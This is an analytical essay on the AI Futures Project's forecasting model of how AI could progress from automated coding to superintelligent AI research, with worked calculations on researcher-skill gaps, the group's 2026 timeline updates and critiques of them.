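The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group measures how far away superintelligence is using differences among people as the unit. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

1. AI becomes able to do all the coding at an AI company. The model estimates when by extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for the supply of computing power and for help from AI.
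2. AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it approaches whatever limit intelligence has.

In the third stage, the group measures distance by the gap between the median researcher at a leading AI company and the best one, and places a "superintelligent AI researcher" two such gaps above the best. It defines superintelligence similarly, as performing two gaps above the best human at virtually all mental work, where a gap is the distance from the median professional to the best. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had already used a multiple of two for AI research.

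The size of "two gaps" depends on whether a gap is a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median researcher's experiments are worth 1 unit each and the best researcher's are worth 4. As a difference, the gap is 3, so the superintelligent researcher's experiments are worth 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 units each. As a ratio, the gap is a factor of 4, so they are worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Ratios suit a model that tracks how often research speed doubles, but they make superintelligence much harder to reach.

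The gap between top and median researchers also affects how fast the model's AI improves. The group combines the ratio between them with estimates of how quickly AI gains research taste and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, then works out whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model's median case, each takes 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improves, although doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations.

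When Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own estimates, it gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43 per cent chance in less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. The group says only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Shockley's counts of papers suggest a large gap between researchers, but they don't measure how well people choose experiments.

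### Doubling the gap

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this gap. The inputs are invented, except that the first case reproduces the 20 per cent slowdown in the group's median case.

Suppose the best researcher's experiments are worth four times the median researcher's. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best, a distance we can divide into four half-gap steps. Each step doubles the speed of research, since two doublings make a factor of four. But ideas get harder to find, so each step needs 2.4 times as much research as the previous one and takes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times as long. If the first step takes 3 months, the four take 3 + 3.6 + 4.3 + 5.2 months, or about 16 in total.

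Doubling the gap on a ratio scale means squaring the factor, so the best researcher's experiments are worth 16 times the median researcher's. If AI still crosses each half-gap as easily as before, there are still four steps, but each makes research four times as fast. Each step then takes 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 times as long as the last, and the total falls to about six and a half months.

The wider gap might instead be harder to cross. If each step still doubles research speed, AI needs eight steps to cover the same distance, and each step takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

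| Assumption | Steps | Time to a superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The best researcher is 4 times as good as the median | 4 | 16 months |
| 16 times as good, and AI crosses the gap as easily | 4 | 6.5 months |
| 16 times as good, and the gap takes twice as many steps | 8 | 50 months |

The same change to the gap can thus make superintelligence arrive much sooner or much later. The AI Futures Project's approach is closer to the second row, because it estimates how fast AI gains taste from how quickly past systems moved through the human range on various measures. The time this took varied from three years for naming photographs to about half a century for chess. The model also applies the estimate to progress beyond the best human, although the estimate comes from progress below that level.

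In all three rows, we have assumed that the final level can be reached. If research ability has a maximum, as in Zener's model, a researcher 64 times as good as the median might be impossible. The group includes a limit to intelligence in its model, but says that it usually has little effect on how long AI takes to reach superintelligence. We would expect this if the assumed limit is well above that level. A simulation that reaches superintelligence is no evidence for B, because the modellers assumed B when they chose the limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a rival analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that estimates progress from trends in software efficiency, also acknowledges that its results depend significantly on guesswork.

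### The forecasts of 2026

In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating that date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how fast AI revenue is growing. The forecasts became only slightly earlier.

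A much larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of a SAR before 2029. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

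These updates mainly concern how soon AI will match the best researchers, which is conclusion A for one profession. Coding speed, revenue and METR's estimate can help predict when that will happen, but they don't measure how far AI could surpass those researchers. They bear on C only indirectly, by suggesting that AI is already speeding up its own development.

Outsiders cannot fully check even that. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates forward, but he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat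 under 50 per cent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the extrapolations themselves. Using data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to dates based on benchmarks, since tasks that a program can mark are tidier than most real research. It is a weaker objection to the November forecast, which relies on METR's estimate of the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Naam hardly uses data from Anthropic, because it has released much less than OpenAI has.
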